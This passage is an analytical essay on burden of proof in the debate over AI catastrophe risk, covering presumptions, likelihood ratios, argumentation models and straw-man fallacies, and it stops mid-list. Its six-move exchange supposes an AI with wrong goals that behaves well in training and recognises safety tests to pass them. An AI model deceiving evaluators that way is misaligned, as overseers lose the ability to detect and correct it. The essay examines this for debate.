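*Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.* Critics rely on this presumption more than any other. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* applies it to the claim that "AI will probably kill everyone", which it says has "a dearth of evidence". The best argument for the presumption is the record of such predictions. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) recalls that Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, told the English around 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Many others have predicted the same since, and every prediction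 whose date has passed was wrong.

Williams calls his version "default scepticism". He writes that crazy things rarely happen, and that the people he is discussing predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. He is sceptical about the speed and scale of superintelligence rather than about catastrophe itself, though people who expect a catastrophe within ten years usually rely on that speed. He concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows of is conclusive, so sceptics must allow that the other side might be right. He thinks this possibility should strongly influence collective decisions.

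Williams also gives an example of scepticism going wrong. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records put the chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached that score in July 2025. If someone who expected rapid progress had said 30%, the result would favour that person's view of AI progress over the forecasters' by 30 to 2.3, or about 13 to 1. The result is good evidence about the speed of progress but little evidence about whether a superintelligent system would kill anyone.

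The principle also leaves open which claims count as extraordinary. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any given decade, so a reasonable person starts by assuming that it won't arrive soon. That would be a fair starting point for a decade picked at random, but in this one, according to Williams, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, both camps accepted the principle but disagreed over which claim was extraordinary. Some advocates think the extraordinary claim is that people will stay in control of machines far more capable than themselves.

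*New technologies have mostly proved manageable.* Aircraft crashed and boilers exploded, and engineers learned from the accidents. A rule due to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of a disaster on the next trial as 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n trials without one. If humanity has survived 98 dangerous technologies, the chance that the next one destroys humanity is 1%. Applying the rule to AI assumes that AI is the same sort of technology, which advocates deny. The record is also biased, because if some technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. People survive near misses and can count them, so a long history with few near misses is still evidence of safety. It is weaker evidence if people avoided disaster only because someone warned them in time.

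*Whoever builds a possibly lethal system must show that it is safe.* The physicists at Los Alamos accepted this burden in 1945. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by a critic of the case for AI catastrophe, recounts how they asked whether an atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in nitrogen. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. According to the talk, they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

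Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. An advocate sees this as a reason not to build one. A critic can reply that the demand is then impossible to meet and amounts to a ban. The critic is right about a demand for certainty, because no builder of anything could meet it, but a company can still produce strong evidence about a particular system before releasing it.

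Caution can favour either side. Dare and Kingsbury admit that the doctors who doubted Marshall and Warren had some excuse. Acid-reducing drugs were very safe and healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks, while the antibiotics Marshall and Warren proposed had known side effects, so it may have been reasonable to ask for more evidence before switching. AI might cure diseases that have no such treatment. Waiting is the dangerous option for people dying of those diseases, and anyone who appeals to safety has to count their deaths too.

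*Whoever asks for a ban must justify it.* Whately also argued for this. The presumption against change seems to count against anyone who wants to abolish a restriction, but Whately allowed them to reply that "every Restriction is in itself an evil". The restriction's defenders then have to prove that it prevents a greater one. A ban on advanced AI would take away the freedom of many researchers and whatever benefits their work might bring, so its supporters must give reasons to think that it would work and that milder measures would not.

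The existing law often decides who loses if doubt remains. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* discusses an example from the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in a property and B is against it. If M stays in doubt, M doesn't invest and B gets his way, so A bears what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion". An advocate who asks a legislature for a ban is in A's position. If the law already required a licence to build advanced AI, a company asking for one would be in that position, even if the evidence were the same.

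These last two presumptions are compatible. A company may fail to show that its system is safe while campaigners fail to show that a worldwide ban would make anyone safer. A legislature in that situation could reasonably reject the ban and still refuse to let the company release the system.

Citing experts doesn't settle which side has to prove its case. Whately thought there was a fair presumption in favour of the most eminent people in a field, but also a counter-presumption that they are biased towards whatever makes them look superior to outsiders. He often gave the two equal weight. Both presumptions apply to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI as much as to Yann LeCun's reassurances.

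### How much evidence each claim needs

Any estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe needs support, whether it is 90%, at least 5% or below 1%. A critic who says "below 1%" is making a claim about the world, just as the advocate is. Someone who says only "I don't know" has nothing to prove, but can't then tell a legislature that the risk is negligible.

The amount of support depends on where the listener starts. A listener who begins at 1% has prior odds of 1 to 99. To bring her to even odds, an advocate needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99, meaning that it is 99 times more probable if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't:

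1/99 × 99 = 1

The table gives the likelihood ratio that would take other listeners to each claim. A ratio below 1 is evidence against catastrophe.

| Listener's starting estimate | "Below 1%" | "At least 5%" | Even odds | "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 1 | 5.2 | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | below 1/11 | already there | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | below 1/99 | already there | already there | 9 |

Persuading the 1% listener of a 90% risk takes evidence about 170 times as strong as persuading them of a 5% risk. It is therefore unfair to reject the 5% claim for lacking evidence that only the 90% claim needs. As the bottom row shows, a critic who wants to bring a listener from 50% to below 1% needs evidence just as strong as the advocate needed to move the 1% listener to 50%.

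Even a ratio as large as 99 can build up from weaker evidence. Five independent observations, each three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, give a combined ratio of 243. Five articles about the same escape by an AI system count as only one observation, because they aren't independent. Ordinary evidence can also overcome very long odds. People rightly believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, even though the odds against that number were millions to one, because the paper would be very unlikely to print it if another number had won. AI catastrophe is harder to establish because the evidence is indirect, so people disagree about the ratio as well as the starting odds.

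Even a low probability needs an argument. *The basic argument for AI safety* starts from the premise that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. Uncertainty alone can't justify that number, because someone could use the same reasoning to give 1% to each of 200 mutually exclusive predictions, and the total would be an impossible 200%. The 1% has to rest on something specific, such as the recent pace of AI progress.

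### When precaution pays

Deciding what to do calls for a different calculation. In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking when:

risk it removes × loss if the disaster happens > cost of the precaution

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. Extinction would then be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A safety measure that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% removes one chance in 10,000 of that loss. This reduction is worth $800 billion, so the government should take the measure if it costs less than that.

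The precaution calculation can lead to the opposite conclusion from the calculation of odds, because it also depends on the size of the loss and on how much of the risk a particular measure removes. The listener who starts at 1% and hears no good evidence should reject the claim that catastrophe is more likely than not, since accepting it would take evidence that raised her odds more than 99-fold. She should still support the measure. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may rightly oppose a national ban if it would only move the research to a country with less careful laboratories.

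*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it usually isn't clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't. More evidence of danger could change only the first view.

### Whether huge stakes would justify anything

If the loss is large enough, even a tiny reduction in risk seems worth any sacrifice. A one-in-a-trillion chance, multiplied by the number of people who might ever live, appears to justify any expense and any cruelty. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

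One reply is that we need evidence that a measure would reduce the risk, no matter how large the possible loss is. The mugger's victim has no more reason to think that paying will bring the reward than that refusing will. Similarly, if nobody can say whether a measure would raise or lower the risk, the best estimate of the reduction is zero, and so is the measure's expected benefit.

Measures to prevent an AI catastrophe can also do enormous harm. A world authority with the power to inspect every computer might lower the risk from AI, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. A fair assessment includes that danger and what else the money could do, such as preventing pandemics.

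People can also limit which means are allowed, whatever the calculation yields. In a New Zealand case that Dare and Kingsbury describe, police found marijuana in a man's pocket, but the judge dismissed the charge because the search was unlawful. The court gave up an accurate verdict to keep the police within the law. A society can rule out violence against AI researchers in the same way.

Some theorists would go further and ignore very small probabilities altogether. This stops the mugger, but it also lets anyone dismiss a 1% risk by dividing it into 10,000 risks of one in a million and ignoring each one.

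The objection is strong against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and trillions of future people, but much weaker against an advocate who argues for a 1% risk and counts only people alive today. Even then, the argument depends mainly on the claim that the safety measure lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000, and that reduction is much harder to estimate than the advocate may admit.

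### Why failing to prove a claim doesn't prove its opposite

An *argument from ignorance* treats a lack of proof for one side as proof for the other. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* reports the legal writer Richard Gaskins's view that people increasingly argue this way in public, insisting that they must be right because nobody can prove them wrong. This can be legitimate in a trial, because the court has to decide with the evidence it has and everyone knows the standard in advance. But an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. Similarly, Godden and Walton point out that defeating a presumption doesn't refute the claim, which becomes an open question again.

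In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". Her reason is that nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than people. Häggström replies that nobody can describe a future invention in full without having already invented it, so her argument would rule out predicting any new technology. Her point does count against anyone who claims to know how such a machine would be built. But even if every argument for the 2030 claim were baseless, it would follow only that the claim is unproven, not that it is false.

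Failing to find proof of a danger is evidence against it if a search would probably have found some had the danger been real. Gary Marcus says that advocates have never properly explained how a superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing everyone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would have found a convincing route by now if the danger were real, and a 10% chance that they would have mistakenly found one if it weren't. The chances of finding nothing are then 40% and 90%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.44. If Marcus is right that they have found nothing, someone who gave the danger a 10% chance of being real should lower that to just under 5%. An advocate may reply that people can't foresee the plans of something much cleverer than they are, just as a weak chess player can't predict how a grandmaster will win. If so, advocates would probably have found no route whether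 or not the danger was real, and the estimate should barely change.

Advocates can make the same mistake by arguing that superintelligence will kill us because nobody has shown that it is safe, which is an argument from ignorance. If they instead argue that nobody should build it because nobody has shown that it is safe, they are proposing a rule for action, like the handyman's refusal to climb, and the harm from being wrong may justify that rule.

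## Tracking how the burden of proof moves during an exchange

A starting presumption decides only who loses if nobody offers any evidence. Once the argument begins, what each side must prove or answer can change with every move, and a judge who loses track may blame the wrong side for failing to answer. Legal theorists and computer scientists have built models that track these changes step by step.

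### What passes between the parties

According to John Henry Wigmore, the duty to produce evidence in a trial can pass from one side to the other, but the risk of nonpersuasion never moves. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary murder trial in California. The prosecution brings evidence that the accused killed someone with malice, and the defence accepts both points. The accused will now be convicted unless the defence produces evidence, so it calls a witness who says the victim attacked first with a knife. The prosecution replies with a witness who says the accused had time to run away.

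In a criminal trial, the defence has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once it has, the prosecution has to persuade the jury that the killing wasn't self-defence, so if the jurors find the two witnesses equally convincing, they have to acquit. In a civil case, the defendant would have to persuade the jury that it was self-defence, and would lose on the same testimony.

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, say that to meet a burden of production, a party needs evidence that would establish the point if nobody replied. This definition also works outside court. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for MIRI, support their claim that AI has no ceiling at the human level with the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A critic now owes a reply, and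 might say that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while running an economy has neither. The burden of production then returns to MIRI. If the exchange ends with the point still in doubt, MIRI hasn't established it, because MIRI made the claim.

### When asking a question is enough

Does a critic shift the burden simply by asking a question, or only by giving a reason for doubt? Gordon and colleagues built Carneades, a mathematical model and a computer program named after a Greek sceptic, partly to handle this problem. In the model, an argument is a set of premises for or against a statement. The parties may have merely stated a premise, or they may have questioned, accepted or rejected it. Who has to produce evidence depends on which of three types the premise belongs to:

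- An *ordinary premise* needs support from the person who relies on it, even if nobody has questioned it.
- An *assumption* holds until someone questions it, and then it needs support.
- An *exception* would defeat the argument, but it counts only if the other side supports it.

Common patterns of argument have *critical questions*, which are standard ways to challenge them. For an argument from expert opinion, these questions cover the expert's credibility, field and reliability, as well as what exactly the expert said, whether other experts agree, and what evidence supports the opinion.

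Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in AI, signed the statement on extinction risk that MIRI quotes. Anyone who argues from their authority has to show that the risk of extinction lies within their expertise, because this is an ordinary premise in Carneades. It isn't obvious that it does, since designing neural networks is a different skill from forecasting their effects on the world. Carneades treats the claim that their opinion is based on evidence as an assumption, so a critic can shift the burden to the person making the argument just by asking what the evidence is.

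A critic who calls the three scientists unreliable has to support that claim, because unreliability is an exception. Gordon and colleagues give the practical reason that it is easier to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than to prove there are none. Disagreement among experts is also an exception, and a critic can immediately point to Yann LeCun. But if one dissenter were enough, hardly any argument from expert opinion would succeed, so a judge also has to decide how much disagreement to require.

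Carneades therefore assigns every statement a standard of proof. An argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold, and the model offers three standards:

- *Scintilla of evidence*: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- *Best argument*: a defensible argument for the statement outranks every defensible argument against it.
- *Dialectical validity*: there is a defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

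| Defensible arguments | Scintilla of evidence | Best argument | Dialectical validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for, none against | Met | Met | Met |
| One on each side, the one for is stronger | Met | Met | Not met |
| One on each side, equally strong | Met | Not met | Not met |
| One on each side, the one against is stronger | Met | Not met | Not met |

The scintilla standard suits the burden of production because it only screens out unsupported claims. It is so weak that a statement and its opposite can both meet it. Dialectical validity would be far too strict for a forecast about AI, because a single unrefuted objection would defeat it, whether it predicted catastrophe or safety. The best-argument standard is closest to what people expect in ordinary debate. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of the three matches a legal standard, but they mention that "beyond reasonable doubt"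 might be a version of best argument that requires the winning argument to be much stronger. The model doesn't rank the arguments, so a jury or judge still has to.

### Settling a tie

Calegari and Sartor focus on cases where the arguments leave the issue undecided. In their model, an argument for a claim that carries a burden of persuasion fails unless it prevails over the arguments against that claim. Every step in the argument must also be secure. If the prosecution's case against self-defence depends on one witness whose reliability is in doubt, the prosecution fails on that issue.

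A judge can apply the model in five steps:

1. List the arguments and the steps each one depends on. An argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion or one of its steps, unless the part it contradicts is stronger.
2. Leave the burdens aside. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, including any that has no attackers. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. Repeat until nothing changes, and mark the rest undecided.
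3. Apply the burdens to the undecided arguments, beginning with the steps that other arguments depend on. Reject an argument for a burdened claim if any of its steps is less than accepted, or if an opposing argument that is no weaker has not been rejected.
4. Accept an undecided argument against a burdened claim, unless one of its steps is rejected or a stronger argument for the claim is accepted.
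5. If there is no burden on either side of a point, accept an argument only if all its steps are accepted and every opposing argument that is no weaker is rejected. Reject it if one of its steps is rejected or a stronger opposing argument is accepted. Otherwise leave it undecided.

Calegari and Sartor apply this to a patient who sues a doctor. Under Italian law, as they describe it, the doctor has to prove that she wasn't negligent, which she could do by showing that she followed the medical guidelines. In their example, the evidence on whether she followed them is evenly balanced, so the doctor loses even though nobody has shown that she ignored them.

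### An exchange of six moves

Suppose an advocate and a critic argue about superintelligence built with current methods:

1. The advocate claims that it would probably cause a catastrophe, because its goals would probably be wrong.
2. The critic asks why its goals would be wrong.
3. The advocate answers that training rewards good behaviour, and a system with the wrong goals could behave well during training.
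4. The critic accepts this, but argues that safety tests would reveal the wrong goals in time to fix them, so a catastrophe isn't probable.
5. The advocate replies that the system could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over, so the tests would miss the problem.
6. The critic answers that it couldn't recognise them, because the testers would copy real working conditions exactly.

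The burden of production has shifted several times. The critic only had to ask a question in move 2 to make the advocate give a reason, but in move 4 the critic raised an exception and had to support it. Neither side has anything to add after move 6, and the judge finds the arguments about testing equally strong. If the tests worked, the critic's argument in move 4 would take priority over the advocate's original argument, because it describes an exception to that argument.

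The table shows each conclusion's label before the judge applies any burden, and under three ways of assigning the burden of persuasion. In the last column, the advocate must prove that a catastrophe is probable, and the critic must prove that the tests would work.

| Conclusion, and who argues for it | No burden applied | Burden on advocate | Burden on critic | Split burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
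| Its goals would probably be wrong (advocate) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| It would probably cause a catastrophe (advocate) | Undecided | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| A catastrophe isn't probable (critic) | Undecided | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Tests would reveal the wrong goals in time (critic) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Rejected |
| Tests would miss the wrong goals (advocate) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Accepted |
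| It could recognise the tests (advocate) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| It couldn't recognise the tests (critic) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Moving the burden from the advocate to the critic reverses the result on catastrophe and changes nothing else. The claim about wrong goals still stands because the critic accepted it, and the claims about testing stay undecided because neither side has the stronger case. Doubt about the tests is enough to defeat whichever side bears the burden, so it defeats the prediction of catastrophe when the advocate bears it and the reassurance when the critic does.

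In the last column, the advocate still has to prove that a catastrophe is probable, but wins because the critic has to prove that the tests would work and can't. Calegari and Sartor call this an inversion of the burden, and their example is a patient who has to prove that a doctor is liable while the doctor has to prove that she wasn't negligent. A judge who asks only who has to prove the main claim could miss the burden that decides the exchange. Splitting the burden this way may be justified, for instance if the critic speaks for a company that runs the tests and keeps the results.

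In Carneades, every statement either meets its standard or doesn't, so the judge can't leave the claim about testing undecided. If the claim that the tests would work has to meet the best-argument standard, it fails on a tie and the advocate wins. Choosing that standard then has the same effect as the split burden.

Decisive evidence would make all these allocations of the burden irrelevant. If the advocate could show with such evidence that the tests would fail to detect the wrong goals, the judge would accept the prediction in step 2, before applying any burden.

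"Accepted" also has a limited meaning here. In the second column, the claim that a catastrophe isn't probable counts as accepted only because the advocate failed to prove that it is. In a discussion about what is true, that failure only leaves the prediction unproven. The philosopher Richard Heck (2013) complains that people often end arguments by saying that it is reasonable to believe their own view because the other side hasn't met its burden. Calegari and Sartor describe an optional final step that would also accept the premises of the winning argument. A judge of an AI debate should skip it, because it would turn the advocate's failure into a finding that the tests work. Even if the critic wins, a catastrophe that "isn't probable" could still have a 40% chance of happening.

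### Rescorla's challenge to defaults

Many philosophers think that speakers don't have to defend every statement that somebody questions. If a speaker says that the sky is blue by day, then on this view a listener who doubts it has to give a reason. Michael Rescorla calls this position *dialectical foundationalism*. His *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009) defends a broadly *egalitarian* alternative, on which speakers have to defend any assertion that someone challenges, even one that sounds safe.

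On the egalitarian view, a critic couldn't treat "new technologies prove manageable" as a default that stands until an advocate refutes it. Eminent speakers would have to defend their claims too. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. A reader could ask why he believes this without first giving a reason to doubt it.

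The usual objection is that a listener could challenge each reason, then the reason for that reason, without end, so nobody could establish anything. In *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, also from 2009, Rescorla answers that this regress is harmless because being justified in a belief is different from justifying it to someone else. A person can know something without being able to satisfy a listener who never stops asking. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, adds that the regress starts only if someone keeps asking, which few people do.

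Bronner (2013), in *Assertions Only?*, offers egalitarians another way out: showing something instead of saying it. A man who says that his watch is broken can take it out of his pocket, and it makes no sense to ask whether a watch is true. Bronner also discusses an anecdote about the pianist Edward Steuermann, who met a man with an essay proving that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. When Steuermann said that he did, the man called him a liar. Steuermann could have settled the matter by playing some for him from memory.

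Similarly, an AI company that says its monitoring catches deceptive systems can let outsiders plant one and watch what happens. But Bronner concedes that a listener can still ask why the demonstration is relevant. With AI, that is the harder question, because catching a planted system today may reveal little about whether the monitoring would catch a far more capable one.

Foundationalists have better replies than the regress argument. *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) gives the example of the Earth's shape, where the evidence for a globe is so overwhelming and well known that a doubter should argue first. Rhode would say this begs the question, because an egalitarian sees nothing wrong with asking for the evidence. In practice the two views hardly differ here, since anyone asked can produce the evidence in a minute. They differ much more over a claim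 like "people always adapt", which may sound obvious but takes work to defend.

The other reply is Ullmann-Margalit's point that some decisions can't wait. Rhode answers that philosophical questions are never urgent. Rhode's case for egalitarianism rests on a sample of 110 philosophy articles, 95% of which aimed to persuade an opponent, and he doesn't extend that case to discussions outside philosophy. Rescorla's rule suits an argument about the probability of catastrophe better than a decision a government must make by a deadline.

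Using default positions in a discussion about truth requires a way to choose them. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) examines rules based on a claim's form, how strongly people believe it and the consequences of error, and concludes that none of them helps.

### Shifting the burden without earning it

Speakers have an incentive to push the burden onto their opponents because, as *Burden of Proof* (1998) points out, merely giving arguments for a claim makes it look questionable. In an example Bodlović describes, a journalist challenged Donald Trump's suspicions about voter fraud, and Trump complained that the journalist had no evidence that fraud *hadn't* happened. Trump had raised the suspicion, so he still owed a reason for it. A judge can catch this move by writing down who made the claim and checking whether that person has supported it yet.

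In the AI dispute, critics can shift the burden of proof by demanding that people who warn of catastrophe prove AI is dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case into numbered premises. Andreessen explicitly demands extraordinary proof for extraordinary claims, but only implies that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. He therefore raises the standard of proof without defending the premise that would justify it. A judge can test whether such a demand replaces a reason by removing it and seeing what argument remains. Andreessen still argues that those who warn of catastrophe contradict themselves by imagining AI that is capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. That is a real objection, so they can't dismiss his whole case as burden-shifting.

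Someone can also oppose early regulation without demanding proof of danger. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He also thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and that the use of AI for bioweapons research is a real threat. His argument may be a poor one, but it is about how governments should work, and an advocate of early regulation has to answer it on those terms.

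An advocate can shift the burden of proof by demanding that AI builders prove their systems are safe. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark argued for banning superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. This ban openly puts the burden on the builders, which is legitimate if its supporters justify it. The demand becomes unfair if nothing could satisfy it. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* argues that nobody could cleanly meet either condition, so the ban would effectively be permanent. A judge can ask the advocate what result would lift the ban and who would certify it. An advocate who can't answer should argue for a permanent ban.

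The burden of proof also shifts when a request for reasons becomes a request for a rival theory. Cappelen and colleagues usefully ask sceptics which story of human survival they are relying on. But a critic who finds a gap in the argument for catastrophe doesn't have to explain how humanity will survive unless they also claim that it will. A judge should therefore check whether the critic has predicted survival or only disputed the argument for catastrophe.

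Advocates can also dismiss critics because of where they publish. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds hardly any scholarly work that rigorously develops the case against existential risk, although that case sometimes gets extensive media coverage. This doesn't mean critics have produced nothing, because a newspaper column meets the burden of production if its argument would succeed unanswered. A journal article that only expresses doubt doesn't meet that burden.

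The hardest shift to judge is a new demand made after someone has met the first one. Suppose the critic in the six-move exchange asks for one case of an AI system recognising that it was being tested. The advocate supplies one, and the critic then asks for a case involving a superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Or suppose a company publishes the test results an advocate asked for, and the advocate then wants a guarantee about every future version. Either new demand could be fair if the first answer revealed a gap in the evidence. The critic might notice, for example, that the system recognised the test only because someone had labelled it as one.

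A judge can guard against unfair demands by asking, before the other side answers, what would meet the demand. Anyone who then asks for more should acknowledge that the other side has met the original demand and explain what is still missing. If they could have made the new demand at the start and give no reason for adding it now, the burden stays with them.

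## Stating the other side's argument fairly

A judge who assigns every burden of proof correctly can still misjudge a debate if one side answers an argument that nobody made. Suppose a critic says that people who warn of AI catastrophe expect machines to wake up and hate us, and explains at length why software can't hate. Barnett and colleagues also reject the case for catastrophe, but they state it more accurately. On their account, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that powerful AI systems would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing other goals. The first critic may be right that software can't hate, but hasn't answered that argument.

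### Distorted, weak and invented opponents

In the *straw man* fallacy, as logic textbooks describe it, an arguer distorts a claim, refutes the distorted version and treats the original as refuted. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a form that doesn't require distorting a claim. As Brian Ribeiro explains in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), the arguer picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents the whole debate. Philosophers now call this a *weak man*.

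An advocate can quote a critic word for word and still build a weak man, by treating one critic's weak argument as the whole opposing case. This would be easy to do with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. The advocate could quote him, list the ways a clever system might prevent a shutdown, and announce that the critics have no case. But other critics have argued the point in far more detail, and by 2023 Schmidt was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

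Scott Aikin and John Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) also describes the *hollow man*, an opponent the speaker has made up. The usual sign is a phrase like "some say", which lets the speaker avoid naming anyone. For example, "Some critics think AI can't do any harm" is a hollow man if no critic thinks that.

Aikin and Casey (2017) point out in *Straw man* that people can recognise a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version. Newcomers to the AI dispute are therefore the easiest to fool, and the people who would spot the error at once are often absent. A judge without the background can at least ask who made the argument and what their exact words were.

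Weak arguments sometimes deserve an answer. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, a woman picks out a "particularly bad" argument from a blogger, who wrote that if gay couples could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She has done nothing wrong, because she doesn't suggest that every opponent of gay marriage reasons this badly. Removing the bad argument also improves the discussion. Aikin and Casey think the tactic becomes a fallacy when a speaker uses it to end the discussion too early or to make opponents look incompetent. By that standard, an essay debunking robot uprisings in films is fair as long as it doesn't conclude that Geoffrey Hinton's worries about AI come from such films.

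### Restating a view so that its holder accepts it

One safeguard is to write out the opponent's argument as numbered premises before objecting to any of them, so that readers can see which step an objection attacks. Katja Grace does this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She wants to list the holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, but she first sets out the argument, with reasons for each step. The first step is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Her reasons include that goal-directed behaviour is economically useful and that training may produce it unintentionally.

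People leave a lot unsaid when they argue, so a writer who lists an opponent's premises will probably have to add some. The opponent should get to check the list, say which premises to delete or add, and see those corrections in print. If the opponent is unavailable, the writer should cite a passage to support each premise and mark any additions.

An opponent's approval of a summary shows only that the argument is theirs, not that it is sound. Approval also can't be an absolute requirement, because people could then escape refutation by rejecting every summary. If the opponent still objects after a round or two of corrections, a judge can compare the summary with what the opponent wrote and decide whether it is fair.

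### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a harder test on the website Econlib (2011), the *ideological Turing test*, in which a person tries to pass for a supporter of a view they reject. The name comes from Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to bet that he could fool more people than Krugman could.

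He planned to enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarians voting. Random guessing would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor who got about 17% of the votes would have blended in perfectly.

A version of Caplan's ideological Turing test for the AI dispute would put a critic among five advocates and an advocate among five critics, each posing as one of the group. The questions would have to require more than slogans, for example by asking why weaker systems wouldn't give enough warning before a dangerous one arrived. Caplan wants to compare people from the same field, so a machine-learning researcher shouldn't compete against a newspaper columnist. Disagreement within each camp would make the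 impostor harder to identify. For example, judges might wrongly pick an advocate who thinks today's language models are a dead end and worries about some future design instead. Contestants would also have to answer in a supervised room, since they could otherwise get a chatbot to write their answers.

Caplan thinks the test can also help judge which position is right. He considers a position less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely if explaining it correctly leads almost automatically to agreement. This won't help much with AI, where well-informed people remain on both sides. Some people also pass for reasons unrelated to judgement. Several of Caplan's readers pointed out that former believers already know the arguments, and that members of a minority hear the majority's views all the time. Passing does show that a person's disagreement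 doesn't come from ignorance of the other side's case.

### When nobody holds the improved version

People in this dispute often urge each other to *steelman*, which means improving an opponent's argument before answering it. Aikin and Casey call this *iron manning* in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016). They see good reasons for it, since a strong opponent is the best test of a view, but they also argue that its misuse shows open-mindedness has limits.

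The main example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* is the Republican politician Eric Cantor, who denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, correctly said that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The claim about overall taxes was much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it. Attributing it to him made Stahl's accurate correction look like a misunderstanding.

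Aikin and Casey give three other signs that improving an argument is a mistake: the argument will probably be irrelevant or unsuccessful even after repair, the repair takes time away from more important issues, or it encourages more bad arguments. In the AI dispute, the biggest danger is probably injustice to critics of the original argument. Suppose an advocate says that extinction by 2030 is certain, and a critic shows that the evidence is nowhere near good enough. If a sympathetic bystander then explains that the advocate "really" meant the risk isn't negligible, the critic seems to have attacked a straw man. Critics get the same help when a friend turns "AI will never do original mathematics" into "AI has uneven abilities".

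Readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay disagreed about how far a critic should improve an opponent's argument. One complained that the essay attacked the claim that AI systems would have alien preferences, which the case for catastrophe doesn't need. This reader argued that a system with merely different preferences could also be dangerous, as a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on the claim about alien preferences, so removing it creates a new argument that they would probably reject.

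Both readers had a point. A critic can satisfy both by stating Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, then separately stating the best argument for the same conclusion and saying who, if anyone, holds it. The reply to the first argument shows whether Yudkowsky and Soares have made their case. Readers who mainly want to know whether AI is dangerous will care more about the reply to the second.

### Rebuilding a critic's argument

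Critics often make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, which seldom list premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six colleagues rebuild three of their arguments. The one that bears most directly on the chance of catastrophe is the *checkpoints argument*:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several distinct checkpoints.
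2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes a threat.
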